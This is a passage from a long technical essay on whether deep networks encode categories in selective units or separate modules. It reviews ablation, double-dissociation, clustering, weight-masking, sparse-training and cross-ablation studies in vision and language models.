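This account fits the timing well, but two of the researchers' results weaken the claim that early selectivity is essential. When they removed the penalty after four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20, so missing the early rise delayed learning but did no lasting damage. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also did harm, and both the penalty and the reward made the network predict a few classes too often at first. The damage might therefore come from any strong interference at a sensitive time. Testing an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property of the units would help separate these explanations. The linear shortcut is also only a conjecture, and the researchers say they don't know how early selectivity helps.

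The account doesn't cover the last block. The waterfall unit, the bed unit and the 20 units for "ski resort" are all in the last convolutional layer of their networks, so there is little reason to regard them as remains of early training.

### From "not needed" to "not informative"

Meta AI compares class selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel the car. It argues that if researchers can train networks that recognise cats without cat neurons, "we shouldn't try to understand DNNs [deep neural networks] by focusing on cat neurons".

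The conclusion doesn't follow for a network that does have cat neurons, because two networks can solve the same problem with different codes. Similarly, one company can file its records by customer and another by date. Filing by customer is therefore unnecessary, but anyone who wants to find a record at the first company still has to know that it files that way. An equally accurate network without a bed unit likewise wouldn't make AlexNet any less dependent on its own.

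The inference does succeed against the more general claim that deep networks encode categories in selective units because recognition requires it. Anyone who makes that claim has to explain why ResNet20 can manage with less than half of its usual selectivity. Findings about selective units in ordinary networks may not apply to networks trained with other methods.

Another reply is that a unit can have low selectivity for classes and high selectivity for a part or an attribute. This reply works for attributes found across many classes, but much less well for parts that only a few classes share. For example, a unit might be on whenever an attribute is present and off otherwise. If the attribute appears in 60% of the pictures of one class and 50% of the pictures of every other, the unit detects it perfectly but has a class selectivity of only $(0.6-0.5)/(0.6+0.5)$, or 0.09. "Facing left" or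 "on grass" might be spread like this. But a perfect wheel detector in a ten-class network, active for cars and trucks and nothing else, has a class selectivity of 0.8. The penalty would act on it almost as strongly as on a unit for cars alone.

Some evidence suggests that other kinds of selectivity matter. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 experiment by Ukita in which ablating units selective for edge orientation did more harm than ablating less selective units. They add that orientation is a far less abstract property than class.

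A class could also depend on a few units in a low-selectivity network, since a barely selective unit can still determine the output if its weights are large. The training experiments measured overall accuracy, so they don't show whether this happens. To find out, researchers would have to ablate units in such a network and record the loss of accuracy for each class, as Zhou and colleagues did in ordinary networks.

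### What would count against the claim

The dispute is hard to settle partly because people state the claim loosely. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that research on single units relies too much on intuition. A striking picture can make people feel they understand a unit, even if the picture doesn't show what the unit usually does or the unit doesn't matter to the network. Leavitt and Morcos recommend that researchers state hypotheses that an experiment could refute, quantify their findings, and test methods meant to help people by trying them on people.

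They illustrate this by improving one hypothesis in steps. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function is too vague to test. "If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons" is testable but weak, because such neurons could exist without being important. A better version predicts that ablating selective units lowers accuracy. The strongest version makes two competing predictions. If networks rely on single units, ablating units selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the units' selectivity. If networks rely more on combinations of units, ablating a combination that represents curves should do more damage than ablating single units.

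The random mixtures that Zhou and colleagues removed don't represent curves or anything else, so their experiment doesn't test the second prediction. A fair test would also need to measure damage on images that weren't used to choose the combination. A single unit counts as a combination, so a search over all combinations will always find one that does at least as much damage as any single unit on the images used in the search.

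Even the strongest version concerns damage to a finished network, so it can't replace the training experiments.

### Training networks to have concentrated codes

Some researchers have tried to produce concentrated codes, because a network would be easier to understand if each task depended on only a few of its parts. Their experiments use small language models and study tasks instead of image classes, but they give an idea of the drawbacks of such a code.

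*Self-Ablating Transformers: More Interpretability, Less Sparsity* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) adds extra weights during training that score the units and attention heads for each input. Only the $k$ highest-scoring ones in a group stay active. The model learns to predict text both with and without this restriction, and the extra weights are removed afterwards, leaving a standard transformer. This method encourages units to specialise, whereas dropout encourages a network to store copies of the same information.

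The researchers trained models of about 3 million parameters on simple children's stories, then traced the connections used to identify a sentence's indirect object, such as the person who is given something. An ordinary model used 79 connections, and the self-ablating ones used between 30 and 70. In the one self-ablating version whose units they examined individually, automatically written descriptions predicted the units' activations slightly better than in the ordinary model, with average scores of 0.46 and 0.41.

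Text prediction got worse, however. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97, an increase of 13% to 22%. The gain is also less certain than the drop from 79 to 30 suggests. Stricter competition didn't reliably produce smaller circuits. The researchers also kept every connection whose effect exceeded a fixed threshold, so a model that divided the same work among many weak connections would appear to have a small circuit too.

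In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the weights instead. They trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each unit could interact with very few others. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

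One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for it has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another indicates whether it is single or double, and an attention head later finds the mark and copies its type. Across the tasks, the selected parts were enough to perform the task, and removing them severely impaired performance. This is stronger evidence than the keep-only test of Bau and colleagues, because the test restricted the entire model and not just one layer.

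Such models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Sparsity also did not remove all sharing. In the more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other work, though much less than in ordinary models. The researchers suggest that a little sharing might be advantageous.

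A later test of individual weights also found a limited gain from sparse training. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short rule for when a weight matters, then checked the rule on new text. A rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the text and at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight occurred where it applied. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the remaining weights passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training therefore greatly raised the share of weights that passed, but most of the remaining weights still had no short rule that passed reliably.

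Model size is another limit. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes interpretable circuits for concrete story elements in a five-layer model trained on simple stories, but notes that the model's small capacity restricts how varied and abstract its features can be.

It is still unclear how much these models reveal about ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues found one encouraging sign in a circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested. The circuit takes an average over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the count and lead the model to close a nested list wrongly. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This suggests that the ordinary models also rely on some kind of average, but they could compute it with many more units.

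## What would make a group of units a module

One reason to call a group of units a module is that it still works when the rest of the model is fixed at its average activation, as Gao and colleagues found for a quotation-mark circuit. Researchers also use the word for a group that does only one job, shares no units with other groups, connects mostly to itself, or does the same job in many settings. A group can have any one of these properties without the others.

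### Five meanings of the word

| Sense | Meaning | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | The group matters for one job | Removing it harms that job and spares the others |
| Disjoint | It shares few or no units with other groups | Lists of important units for different jobs, made by the same method, hardly overlap |
| Structurally separate | It has denser connections inside than to the outside | More of its connection weight stays inside than in random groups of the same size |
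| Self-sufficient | It works when the rest is removed | The job survives a keep-only test that covers every layer |
| Reusable | It serves the same function in new combinations | A class added after training, which needs the same feature, also depends on the group |

Concentration alone meets only part of the first sense, which also requires that the network still recognize other classes when the units are removed. It gives no information about overlap, connections or reuse. A test that keeps only a few units, such as the one that kept 20 of 512 for "ski resort", supports self-sufficiency only within the layer tested.

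Structural separation can't apply to those 20 units, because units in the same layer of a standard convolutional network have no connections to each other. A structurally separate group has to span at least two layers. Specialisation and reuse can also conflict. A group of units that detects snow and helps the network recognise ten classes is reusable and specialised for snow, but it isn't specialised for any of the ten classes.

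Psychologists also disagree about what "module" means. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, notes that the philosopher Jerry Fodor's modules are innate, hard-wired and closed to information from elsewhere in the mind, while the psychologist Max Coltheart's definition requires none of these properties. Bullinaria would prefer that people stop using the word. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, starts from the everyday sense in which a stereo system is modular, because each component contributes somewhat independently to the whole.

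The fourth step of the argument requires more than that, because a network that encodes categories in separate parts must have groups of units that are specialised, disjoint and self-sufficient.

### Counting the units

The lists of 20 important units for each of 365 scene classes have 7,300 entries in total. The layer has 512 units, so each unit appears on an average of 14.3 lists. If half of the units appeared on no list, the others would average 28.5. The layer has enough units for only 25 lists that don't overlap, so the classes must share units if each of them depends mainly on 20.

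The experimenters chose the length of 20, and the units near the bottom of a list may matter little. But shorter lists would still overlap, because the layer has room for only 128 separate groups of four units, or 256 groups of two, and there are 365 classes. All the classes could have their own units only if most had just one. "Ski resort" needs more than one, because the network still recognised many ski resorts after losing the four most important units.

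An experimenter who compares classes two at a time can easily miss this sharing. If the lists were random, two of them would share only 20 × 20/512, or about 0.8, units on average, and about 44% of pairs would share none. Removing the units for "ski resort" might then spare "beach", and the reverse, even though the average unit on either list would also be on the lists of about 14 other classes. Real lists aren't random, and similar classes probably share more units than this and dissimilar ones fewer. Removing one class's units would then spare a dissimilar class even more often.

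Classes can also share units when a network has enough to give each class its own. The audio model that Kawamura and colleagues studied has 36,864 units and about 102 selective units per class, so there was room for 361 classes to have separate groups. "Anger" and "happiness" still shared 22 selective units. A natural explanation is that those units respond to something the two emotions have in common.

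### Modules for attributes

A defender of modularity can accept the counting argument and reply that the modules are for attributes, such as snow or water, rather than for classes. The counts are consistent with this reply. Suppose a layer has 102 non-overlapping groups of five units, one group per attribute, and each of the 365 classes needs four attributes. Each class then depends on 20 units, and each group serves 14.3 classes on average. There are over four million ways to choose four attributes out of 102, so every class could easily have a different combination.

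The reply is sound, but accepting it means dropping part of the original claim, because no class in this layer has its own module. "Ski resort" is encoded as a pattern across four groups, and each group is part of many patterns. The code for classes is therefore distributed, even though the code for attributes is modular.

The claim that a network has modules shared across classes risks becoming true of every network. Given any set of lists of the units that matter most for each class, a researcher can group the units that appear on exactly the same lists. These groups never overlap, because each unit belongs to only one, and many may contain a single unit. To make a claim that could fail, the researcher has to name the attribute a group encodes first, and then show that the group does the same thing in every class with that attribute.

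Stated that way, the reply can be tested. In the imaginary layer, each class's list includes either all of a group or none of it, so two classes share 0, 5, 10 or 15 units. Two random lists would share 0, 1 or 2 units in about 95% of cases. Removing the snow group should also harm every class that relies on snow, including any class added later by training only its output weights.

### The inference from selective damage

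Neuropsychologists inferred the parts of a system from damage long before anyone ablated a deep network. Davies traces the use of double dissociation to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 considered patients whose temporal-lobe damage impaired their ability to tell things apart by sight. Teuber asked whether other areas also contribute to this ability and whether the temporal lobes contribute to anything else.

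Even if such a patient can still tell things apart by touch, the damaged area might serve both senses, and touch might just be harder to disrupt. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with an injured knee who can walk but not run, although both need the knee. To rule out the possibility that touch is just harder to disrupt, Teuber asked for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who can tell things apart by sight but not by touch. If both patients exist, the best explanation seems to be that each area contains something that one task needs and the other doesn't.

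Even two opposite patterns can come from a single system. For example, light damage might leave a network at 60% on task 1 and 90% on task 2, while heavy damage leaves it at 40% and 10%. The lightly damaged network does better on task 2 than on task 1, and the heavily damaged one does the reverse, but only because the amount of damage differs and the two tasks suffer from it at different rates. Psychologists call this a resource artefact. To exclude it, each damaged system has to do better than the other on one of the tasks, whereas here the lightly damaged network does better on both.

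Davies also lists the method's assumptions about patients: the mind consists of components, damage removes components without reorganising the rest, and all healthy people have the same components. Ablation meets the last two conditions better than brain damage does, because the remaining weights stay as they were unless the network is retrained, and an experimenter can damage many copies of the same network. But the first assumption, that there are separate components, is what the argument about deep networks is supposed to establish. According to the abstract of *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks*, patterns of deficits likewise identify the components if one already assumes discrete components with specific functions.

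### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. It has 3,510 transistors and ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Jonas and Kording simulated the processor, removed one transistor at a time, and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

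Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385, or 11%, stopped one or two games. Some stopped exactly one, so an experimenter could claim to have found a transistor specific to Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors help carry out simple functions, such as addition, and a game presumably fails if it needs the missing function to start. Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would carry over to other games.

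The processor does have modules, including registers that hold numbers, a decoder for instructions and a unit for arithmetic, and every game uses them. The lesions didn't reveal these modules because the experiment sorted the damage by game, and no module serves only one game. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* similarly concludes from lesions to a simple electrical system that double dissociations typically don't reveal modules even where they exist. Class labels could mislead in the same way. Someone who tested only ambulances, beds and beaches might have called the trade-sign unit an ambulance unit.

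Jonas and Kording partly defend lesion experiments, which they say could have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, such as one kind of sum. A comparable test for a classifier would use pairs of pictures that differ in one feature, such as the same slope with and without snow. Jonas and Kording also accept that removing something larger, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but they regard locating a function as only a first step towards understanding it.

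A classifier also differs from the processor in two ways. Researchers can test a unit on hundreds of classes, whereas three games are too few to check well whether a transistor is specific to one of them. Training also adjusts a classifier's units according to the class labels, while the 6502 was a general-purpose chip whose transistors were not designed around Donkey Kong. A classifier could therefore have a unit for a class, even though the chip could not have a transistor for a game. But the experiment still shows that impairing only one class when removed is not enough to establish that a unit is for that class.

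### A double dissociation in a reading network

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, presents the opposite case, a network that produces a double dissociation without separable components. It reproduces a pattern seen in two patients with reading disorders, whose scores Bullinaria gives. CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Each patient read one kind of word better than the other patient did, so a resource artefact doesn't explain the difference. Plaut's network shows that this pattern isn't enough to infer that the brain has a module for each kind.

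The network that Plaut damaged converts the spellings of 40 words into their meanings, and then the meanings into speech sounds. According to Bullinaria, it has 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with hidden layers of ten units in between. Another ten "clean-up" units take in the pattern of meaning and, if it is imperfect, shift it towards the meaning of a known word. A similar group does this for speech sounds. Concrete words have more active features of meaning than abstract ones, but both kinds pass through the same units.

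With a fifth of the connections from the letters to the first hidden layer removed, the network still read 53% of concrete words and 25% of abstract ones, averaged over 50 random lesions. The pattern reversed when 70% of the connections from the meaning units to their clean-up units were removed, with 28% of concrete words and 43% of abstract ones read correctly. Concrete words have richer patterns and so get more help from the clean-up units. This makes them survive damage to the direct route better, but they are hurt more by damage to the clean-up units. *Commentary on Thomas* observes that, by standard reasoning, this reversal would be evidence of separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

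Bullinaria replies that the dispute is mainly about terminology. The two sites of damage contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and one could call each site a module. This supports a weaker inference, that a double dissociation implies some difference between the two sites. But the clean-up pathway is neither specialised for concrete words nor able to read them by itself, so the dissociation still does not show that there is a module for concrete words.

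Malharin and colleagues make even the weaker inference less secure. They report that damage at either of Plaut's sites could produce either deficit, depending on which connections were lost. They then built a simpler network that connects 51 letter units directly to 113 units for features of meaning, and the meaning units also connect to each other. They trained it on 80 words from ten different starting points and copied each trained network ten times, giving 100 simulated patients. When they removed between 10% and 80% of the connections from the letters, most networks did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units produced selective deficits only for concrete words.

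This is weaker evidence than Plaut's averages. Malharin and colleagues measured how far the output was from the correct meaning, not how many words the network got right, and they counted imbalances of any size in either direction. Random lesions will nearly always produce some in both directions. If the difference between two tasks averages zero and has a standard deviation of 5 points, the largest imbalance in each direction among 100 lesions will typically be about 12 points. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* explains apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network as the tails of a bell curve. A researcher who ablates hundreds of units and reports the two most striking results runs the same risk.

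### Whether larger networks rescue the inference

Bullinaria and Chater (1996) defend the inference by arguing that double dissociations in distributed networks typically don't "scale up". Bullinaria explains that in a small network, a single hidden unit can supply so much of an output's total input that losing it changes answers almost arbitrarily, and the unit acts as a module. In his networks with ten inputs and ten outputs, many single contributions were larger than the output's total input when there were 30 hidden units, because contributions of opposite sign partly cancelled, but very few were when there were 100.

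As the networks grew, the double dissociations turned into single ones, in which items that followed a general rule survived more damage than exceptions did. Plaut's network, with ten units in each hidden layer, is small by this standard.

But Bullinaria also got a double dissociation in a network with 100 hidden units and no separate parts. He trained it on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, and showed it the irregular ones about 30 times as often, which roughly made up for their irregularity. The network then lost mostly regular or mostly irregular items, depending on how much he removed and whether he removed units or connections. Particular amounts of damage gave a full crossover. Misleading double dissociations are therefore rarer in larger networks, but still possible.

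It is also unclear whether this defence applies to image classifiers. They are far larger than Bullinaria's networks, yet a single unit in AlexNet can determine whether the network recognises many of the youth hostel images. By his standard, the layer containing that unit isn't fully distributed, so a double dissociation in it may reflect two influential units rather than two separate subsystems.

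A single unit can produce opposite deficits. Suppose it raises the score for "ski slope" and lowers the score for "beach". Damage that weakens the unit harms recognition of ski slopes, while damage elsewhere that makes it more active harms recognition of beaches. Kadlec and van Rooij point to a stricter pattern called reversed association, in which performance on two tasks moves together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. One quantity that always moves performance on the two classes in opposite directions can't produce this pattern. According to Kadlec and van Rooij, the pattern is sufficient to infer at least two processes. But two processes can still share all their units, as in the earlier example of tasks that depend on the sum and the difference of two activations.

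Davies defends the inference on different grounds. He argues that neuropsychologists never needed double dissociation to prove that modules exist, since they infer the best available explanation. Networks like Plaut's add rival explanations to the comparison. Chater, who co-wrote the defence with Bullinaria, similarly holds that each such inference must be judged on its merits and in light of other evidence.

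A double dissociation is stronger evidence for modules if the rival explanation would rarely produce one. Suppose that separate modules always give a double dissociation, and that random lists of 20 units give one whenever two lists don't overlap, which is 44% of the time. One successful pair of classes is then 2.3 times as likely with modules as with random lists, and ten successful pairs, drawn at random from 20 different classes, are over 3,000 times as likely. The most informative pairs are those most likely to share units, because if the experimenter picks only very different classes, a network with overlapping groups, like the ring of scenes, may also give a double dissociation every time, and ten successes would be almost no evidence for modules.

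## Tests of whether the groups are separate

Researchers have tested in three ways whether trained networks have groups of units that are specialised, disjoint and self-sufficient. They have looked for clusters in the connections, searched for the weights that a single job needs, and ablated the units for one job to see which other jobs the network then does worse.

### Clusters in the connections

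Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. Each unit is a point, and the strength of the link between two units is the size of the weight that connects them, ignoring its sign. An algorithm divides the units into 12 clusters and tries to keep the strong links inside them. The normalised cut measures how well it succeeds:

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}$$

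$W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the links from cluster $X_i$ to units outside it. $\operatorname{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all links to the cluster's units, counting internal links twice, once for each unit they join. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's link strength that goes to units outside it. This share is zero for completely isolated clusters and about 92% (11/12) for 12 equal clusters chosen at random.

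A low share doesn't necessarily indicate modules. If a network has 48 equally wide layers, each linked equally strongly to the next, cutting it into 12 blocks of four successive layers gives an average share of 23%, although no part of any layer is separate from the rest. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with copies of the same depth in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. The table shows the results for six networks trained on ImageNet, converted from n-cuts into shares.

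| Network | Link strength leading outside the cluster | The same in shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Every network was more clustered than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, so the trained weights have some cluster structure. But the difference is at most about 5 percentage points, and in VGG-16 almost two thirds of a typical cluster's link strength is in links to other clusters. An earlier paper from the same project, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

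The results for smaller networks were mixed. A version of VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 was reliably more clustered than its shuffled copies only if the researchers trained it with dropout and then pruned 90% of its weights. Without dropout or pruning, 68% of the link strength led outside the clusters, compared with 32% in the shuffled copies, so the network was much less clustered than a random arrangement of the same weights.

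Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained networks on pictures of two digits side by side. In one task, both digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it would help to process each half of the picture separately first. The results support their explanation. Before pruning, the share of link strength leading outside the clusters was 3.7 points lower than in shuffled copies for the sum task, but only 0.5 points lower for the naming task.

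Another experiment tests the question of categories more directly, and its result counts against modules. Filan and colleagues mixed pictures of digits with pictures of vertical lines, which the network had to count, and gave each kind of picture its own five classes. If networks handled different classes in different parts, these networks should be more clustered than networks trained on a single kind of picture. But 69% of the link strength led outside the clusters, between the 61% for lines alone and the 74% for digits alone. When both kinds of picture appeared in all ten classes, the share was slightly lower, at 66%. Filan and colleagues caution that the line pictures are artificial, so the result may not generalise.

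Clusters found from the weights alone might not have distinct functions. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) examines whether parts of a network are specialised, and Han and colleagues cite it as evidence that modularity sometimes emerges without anyone designing it. A survey, *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), describes one experiment in which two modules specialised because they were only sparsely connected, and another in which ordinary training of several parallel modules was not enough to make them specialise well. Structural separation can therefore encourage specialisation, but the separation in the first experiment was imposed, and it was probably much stronger than the few points measured in ordinary classifiers.

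### A mask for each function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from a function and searched for the weights that perform it. They looked at weights because two functions can share a unit and still use different weights.

Csordás and colleagues freeze a trained network and learn a mask that keeps or removes each weight. Every weight starts with a 90% probability of being kept. They then train these probabilities on examples of a single function, such as addition, with a penalty for keeping weights, so that a weight stays only if removing it would make the network worse at the function. The final mask only keeps or removes weights, because rescaling them might teach the network something new. A penalty that is too weak leaves unnecessary weights in place, and one that is too strong removes necessary ones, so they raise it until performance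 on the full task begins to fall, then lower it slightly.

They first trained networks to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which one to perform. One network was a standard feedforward network, and the other was an LSTM, which processes its input in several steps and has a memory. The table gives the accuracy with different sets of weights.

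| Weights left in the network | Feedforward: addition | Feedforward: multiplication | LSTM: addition | LSTM: multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those for addition | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Only those for multiplication | 1% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| All except those for addition | 13% | 69% | 2% | 6% |
| All except those for multiplication | 20% | 17% | 1% | 2% |

In the first two rows, the two sets of weights look like perfect modules, since each can do its own job and not the other. The last two rows show that the sets overlap. Removing the weights for addition from the LSTM also destroys multiplication, which could not happen if multiplication had its own weights. A keep-only test can therefore make two functions look separate even when both need some of the same weights. Most of the sharing was in the input and output layers.

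The second experiment tested reuse. The networks had to calculate $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate input and output units for each sum. A network with a reusable module for addition would use it for both. Instead, the networks learned addition twice. After Csordás and colleagues removed the weights for the first sum, the feedforward network was still 94% accurate on the second, and the LSTM was 100% accurate. To check that the method could detect reuse, they edited a network by hand to send both sums through the same hidden weights, and the masks correctly showed almost complete sharing.

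The two experiments suggest that how many weights two operations share depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on what they compute. Addition and multiplication share many weights even though they are different functions, while two identical additions share few. Separate weights are therefore not enough to show that a network divides its work by function.

The weights a mask finds are also not the only ones that can perform a function. When the researchers restored the input and output layers but left out the hidden weights for one of the sums, accuracy on that sum was still around 90%. They conclude that the hidden layers contain several subnetworks that can each do the addition.

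Csordás and colleagues found a similar lack of reuse in language. They trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves, and the training data included every kind of command. They then learned a mask from examples in which "jump" was never combined with other words. If the networks applied general rules, the remaining weights should also have handled the combinations, but accuracy on those combinations fell sharply. In the LSTM's last layer, the mask had removed almost half of the weights for the "jump" move. The networks apparently used some weights only for particular combinations.

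### Weights that serve a single class

In their last experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained convolutional networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and learned a mask for all ten. They then learned more masks from images of only nine classes, leaving out a different class each time. If the ten-class mask kept a weight and a nine-class mask removed it, that weight served only the missing class. The researchers left the output weights for the missing class in place, so the network could still give that class as an answer.

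Removing these weights for one class lowered performance on that class by 40% to 60% in a small network and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, a much deeper one. Performance on the other classes fell only slightly. After losing the weights for "airplane", the small network misclassified aeroplanes as birds and ships, which also often appear against a blue background. Removing the weights for "cat" improved its performance on "dog", and removing those for "dog" improved its performance on "cat".

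This is some of the best evidence that individual classes have parts of a network to themselves. But these weights are only the ones left after removing all those that the other nine classes need. The experiment shows that each class has some weights of its own, but not that the network could recognise the class with those weights alone. The confusion between aeroplanes and ships suggests that the shared weights also contribute evidence for both, such as the blue background.

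Mask training may also exaggerate the effect. A mask trained without aeroplanes is rewarded for making the network less likely to answer "airplane", because that answer is always wrong in its training images. Some of the damage could therefore come from training the mask to suppress that answer, rather than from dropping weights that the other nine classes don't use. A mask trained on all ten classes, but with no reward or penalty for the "airplane" score on other images, would help separate the two effects.

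In the small network, removing a class's weights did about 30% to 40% more damage after training with dropout. This is surprising because Zhou and colleagues had found that dropout makes classes depend less on single units. The two results can both be true if dropout gives a class a larger set of interchangeable parts, since losing one part would then do little harm while losing the whole set would do severe harm. In that case, concentration in a few units and separation between classes would be different properties, and a training method could reduce one while increasing the other.

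### Ablating the units for one class and testing others

Cross-ablation extends the logic of double dissociation to many tasks by removing the units that matter for one task and measuring the damage to all the others. Han and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Dobs and colleagues trained convolutional networks on both faces and objects. The networks developed two distinct subnetworks, one for recognising faces and one for classifying objects. This is evidence of separation, but the two tasks differ more than the classes "ski resort" and "mountain" do. Recognising faces depends on differences between individuals of the same kind, which a network has to ignore when it classifies objects.

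In *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022), Hayne, Suresh and colleagues removed whole groups of units from AlexNet and measured the effect on single classes. For each of 50 classes, they sorted the units in every layer into 16 groups of equal size, based on how much more strongly the units respond to that class than to others and how active the units are on average. They then set all the units in one group to zero and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 classes.

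Removing the group that was both the most selective and the most active did by far the most damage. Removing it from the third convolutional layer lowered "bookcase" by almost 300 places, but removing any group from any layer never lowered "junco", a kind of bird, by more than 60. Removing the same group also did the most damage in VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, although other groups also mattered in the last two. Groups that responded less to a class than to others also carried a lot of information about it, but removing them didn't affect how well the network recognised it.

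These results help explain why selectivity alone predicts damage so poorly, because a selective unit that is rarely active contributes little. They provide less evidence about whether the groups are separate, because Hayne and colleagues scored the damage to the class for which they chose each group. Each group contains a sixteenth of a layer's units, and removing that many highly active units might harm many other classes too.

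Pochinkov and colleagues found that ablating units in a vision transformer harmed related groups of classes together. As a control, they measured how much the lists of units selected for different groups of classes overlapped, then made the same measurement in an untrained transformer with random weights. The pattern was quite similar. Two groups of vehicles shared more units after training than before, but many other overlaps were already present in the untrained network.

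The researchers take this as a sign that training refines a structure already present before training. A simpler explanation is that they selected units by activation, and similar pictures produce similar activations even in a random network. In that case, part of the overlap comes from the similarity of the pictures rather than from how the network classifies them. Studies that claim related categories share units should therefore include an untrained network for comparison.

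Pochinkov and colleagues also tested whether the selected units have similar connections. They grouped the units in each layer by their incoming weights, making 96 equal groups per layer in the vision transformer, and counted the selected units in each group. The selected units were concentrated in fewer groups in the trained networks than in the random ones. This concentration was strongest in early layers of the vision transformer, and stronger in early and late layers than in the middle of the language model Mistral 7B. Similar connections are therefore only a partial guide to which units serve a class.

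### Four domains in six language models

Han and colleagues ran a much larger cross-ablation in August 2026. They wanted to know whether language models divide their work in the way the human brain seems to, with different networks for language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and reasoning about the physical world. They used six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks:

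- 8 language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject
- 20 formal reasoning tasks, including arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of computer code
- 9 physical reasoning tasks, such as predicting whether an object floats or sinks
- 9 social reasoning tasks, such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that are almost the same but have different correct answers. The researchers used attribution patching to list the top 0.1% of units for each task, or about 1,300 to 2,500 units, depending on the model.

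They then compared the lists using the Jaccard index, the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index averaged 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. An algorithm that was not given the domains sorted the tasks into four groups by their overlap. These groups nearly matched the domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

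Han and colleagues used counterfactual ablation to test whether the units matter. While the model performed one task, they replaced the activations of another task's top units with misleading ones from the other version of the prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when both tasks were from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not. The table gives the results for each domain, with overlap measured by the Jaccard index.

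| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss within the domain | Loss in other domains from ablating this domain's units | Loss in this domain from ablating other domains' units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

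Language was the most separate domain. For social reasoning, the differences in accuracy loss were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. In each of the six models, within-domain losses (18.2 to 26.4 points) were larger than cross-domain losses (2.1 to 3.8 points).

The overall average of 25.9 points is weighted heavily toward formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Some of these tasks are closely related, such as adding two numbers and adding three. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be about 19 points, still far above the loss across domains.

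The units for different domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, and only the language units were also common in the early layers. The network therefore had no separate region for social reasoning, even though the lists of important units differed between domains.

### How much the lists overlap

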